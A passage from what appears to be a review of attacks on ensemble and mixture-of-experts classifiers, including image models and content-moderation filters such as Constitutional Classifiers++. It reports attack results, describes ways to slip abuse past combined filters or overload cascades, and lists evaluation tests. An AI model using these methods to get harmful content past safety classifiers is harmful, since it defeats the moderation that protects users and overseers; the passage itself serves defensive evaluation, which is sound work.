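Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, ran a joint attack on the router and one chosen expert. Their image classifier has to resist three kinds of change, which differ in what is limited: the largest change to any pixel value, the straight-line distance from the original image, or the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A network trained against one kind is often weak against another.

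They trained one network against the first of the three kinds of image change and another against the third, then trained a curve of intermediate networks between them. Four networks on the curve serve as the experts, one for unaltered images and one for each kind of change. The experts differ in only three layers and share the rest. A setting called the tolerance controls how specialised they may be. At a tolerance of 2, an expert's accuracy under its worst kind of attack must be within 2 percentage points of that of the best network on the curve.

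The joint attack changes pixel values within a fixed bound. It pushes the router towards the wrong expert, the one for summed changes, while making that expert misclassify the image. The table gives the mixture's accuracy.

| Images | Tolerance | AutoAttack, limit per pixel value | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.3% | 9.7% |
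| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 | 42.9% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 47.5% | 15.7% |

A developer who looked only at AutoAttack results would choose a tolerance of 10, which is the worst choice under the joint attack. Zhang and Wang chose 2 for this reason.

Their figures also weaken the claim that the mixture beats earlier methods. Under AutoAttack with a limit on how much each pixel value can change, the best earlier method kept 18.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 40.5% on ImageNet-100. If the joint attack used the same bounds, the mixture's true accuracy under attack is at most 14.6% and 38.2%. The earlier methods have no router to attack, but an attack designed for them might lower their accuracy too.

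### Random teams

In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers on different subsets of the input features. For each query, they drew about three at random and averaged their outputs. An attack that used only the final label succeeded every time against a single classifier and 32.5% of the time against the randomly drawn classifiers.

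Randomness contributed little to this drop, since the attack succeeded only 35.6% of the time without it. When the researchers left out their method for choosing features, the rate rose to 51.5%. The test used 600 rows of artificial numbers and an attack designed for a filter that gives consistent answers, so an attack designed for inconsistent answers might succeed more often. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues did not attack the members separately.

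### What the extra protection costs

Diversity increases false blocks under block-if-any, because members that miss different attacks may also wrongly flag different harmless comments. If three members each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless comments and never the same ones, the filter blocks 0.3% of them. To return to 0.1%, the operator must raise the members' thresholds, which lets more abuse through. An averaging filter has one threshold on the combined score, so the operator can set the overall false-block rate directly.

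Time and computing power depend on how the classifiers are arranged. Classifiers that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one. Suppose the first stage of a cascade takes 20 milliseconds, the second takes 300, and 5.5% of items reach the second. The average time is 36.5 milliseconds, but an escalated item takes 320. An attacker could increase the computing load by sending many borderline items. If half of all traffic reached the second stage of Constitutional Classifiers++, the system's total computation would rise about ninefold, because the first-stage probe uses almost none.

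ARHOCD can't score the rephrasings until the language model has generated them. With three detectors and four rephrasings, it then runs 15 classifications per comment. The nine-expert image mixture needs roughly nine times as much computation per image as a single expert, and it took about 240 GPU-hours to train.

Fine-tuning several members from one base model saves development work but can undo the diversity that the operator wants from an ensemble, as the weak spot shared by the two BERT-based toxicity classifiers suggests. An operator can check for this before deployment by attacking each member and counting how many of the successful attacks the other members also miss. A proposed member that catches almost nothing the others miss adds false blocks and delay for little benefit.

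### What a sound evaluation reports

None of the six recent studies describes a complete set of tests or a comparison between attackers who know the aggregation rule and those who don't.

| Study | What the system classifies | Attack on members | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Chatbot exchanges | None reported | Human red-teaming |
| Chai and colleagues | Online text | None in the outline of experiments | Known and new text attacks |
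| Zhang and Wang | Images | Joint attack on the router and one expert | AutoAttack |
| Meymani and Razavi-Far | Images | None reported | Gradient attacks through the mixture |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Images | Single experts tested, but the attack's target is unclear | Gradient attacks |
| Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues | Artificial numbers | None reported | Label-only query attack |

A sound evaluation of a combined moderation filter would include these tests:

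1. Compare the ensemble with its best single member at the same rate of false blocks.
2. Attack each member with a method adapted to it. Submit every resulting input to all the other members and to the full filter, and count the joint misses.
3. Attack several smooth versions of the aggregation rule, such as the average score and the weakest remaining member, and submit the results to the real rule. The CrossMax re-evaluation shows why this step is needed.
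4. Attack the whole filter through its decisions alone, and report flagged queries as well as total queries.
5. If the filter has a router, attack the router and an expert together. If it draws members at random, report the chance of success after several submissions.
6. Run every attack on an undefended classifier too. If that classifier survives, the attack is too weak.
7. Repeat the tests for false flagging, which may need only one fooled member.

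The evaluator should combine the results item by item and count an item as correctly handled only if the filter classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose three attacks get 30, 25 and 20 of the same 100 abusive comments past a filter. The strongest attack alone succeeds 30% of the time, but if the three succeed on different comments, an attacker who can try all of them gets 75 through.

To measure the value of a secret rule, the evaluator should run the same attacks with the rule known and with it hidden, keeping everything else the same, including the members, the test items and the number of queries. Human reviewers who don't know which condition produced the altered comments should also check that the comments keep their original meaning.

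Such a test needs many items because the difference may be small. In the earlier example with two equally likely rules, secrecy lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points. At success rates near 40%, detecting that gap takes about 3,000 items per condition, assuming different items in each, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. With 100 items per condition, the gap would have to be about 19 points for the test to detect it with the same probability. Testing the same items in both conditions usually reduces the number needed.
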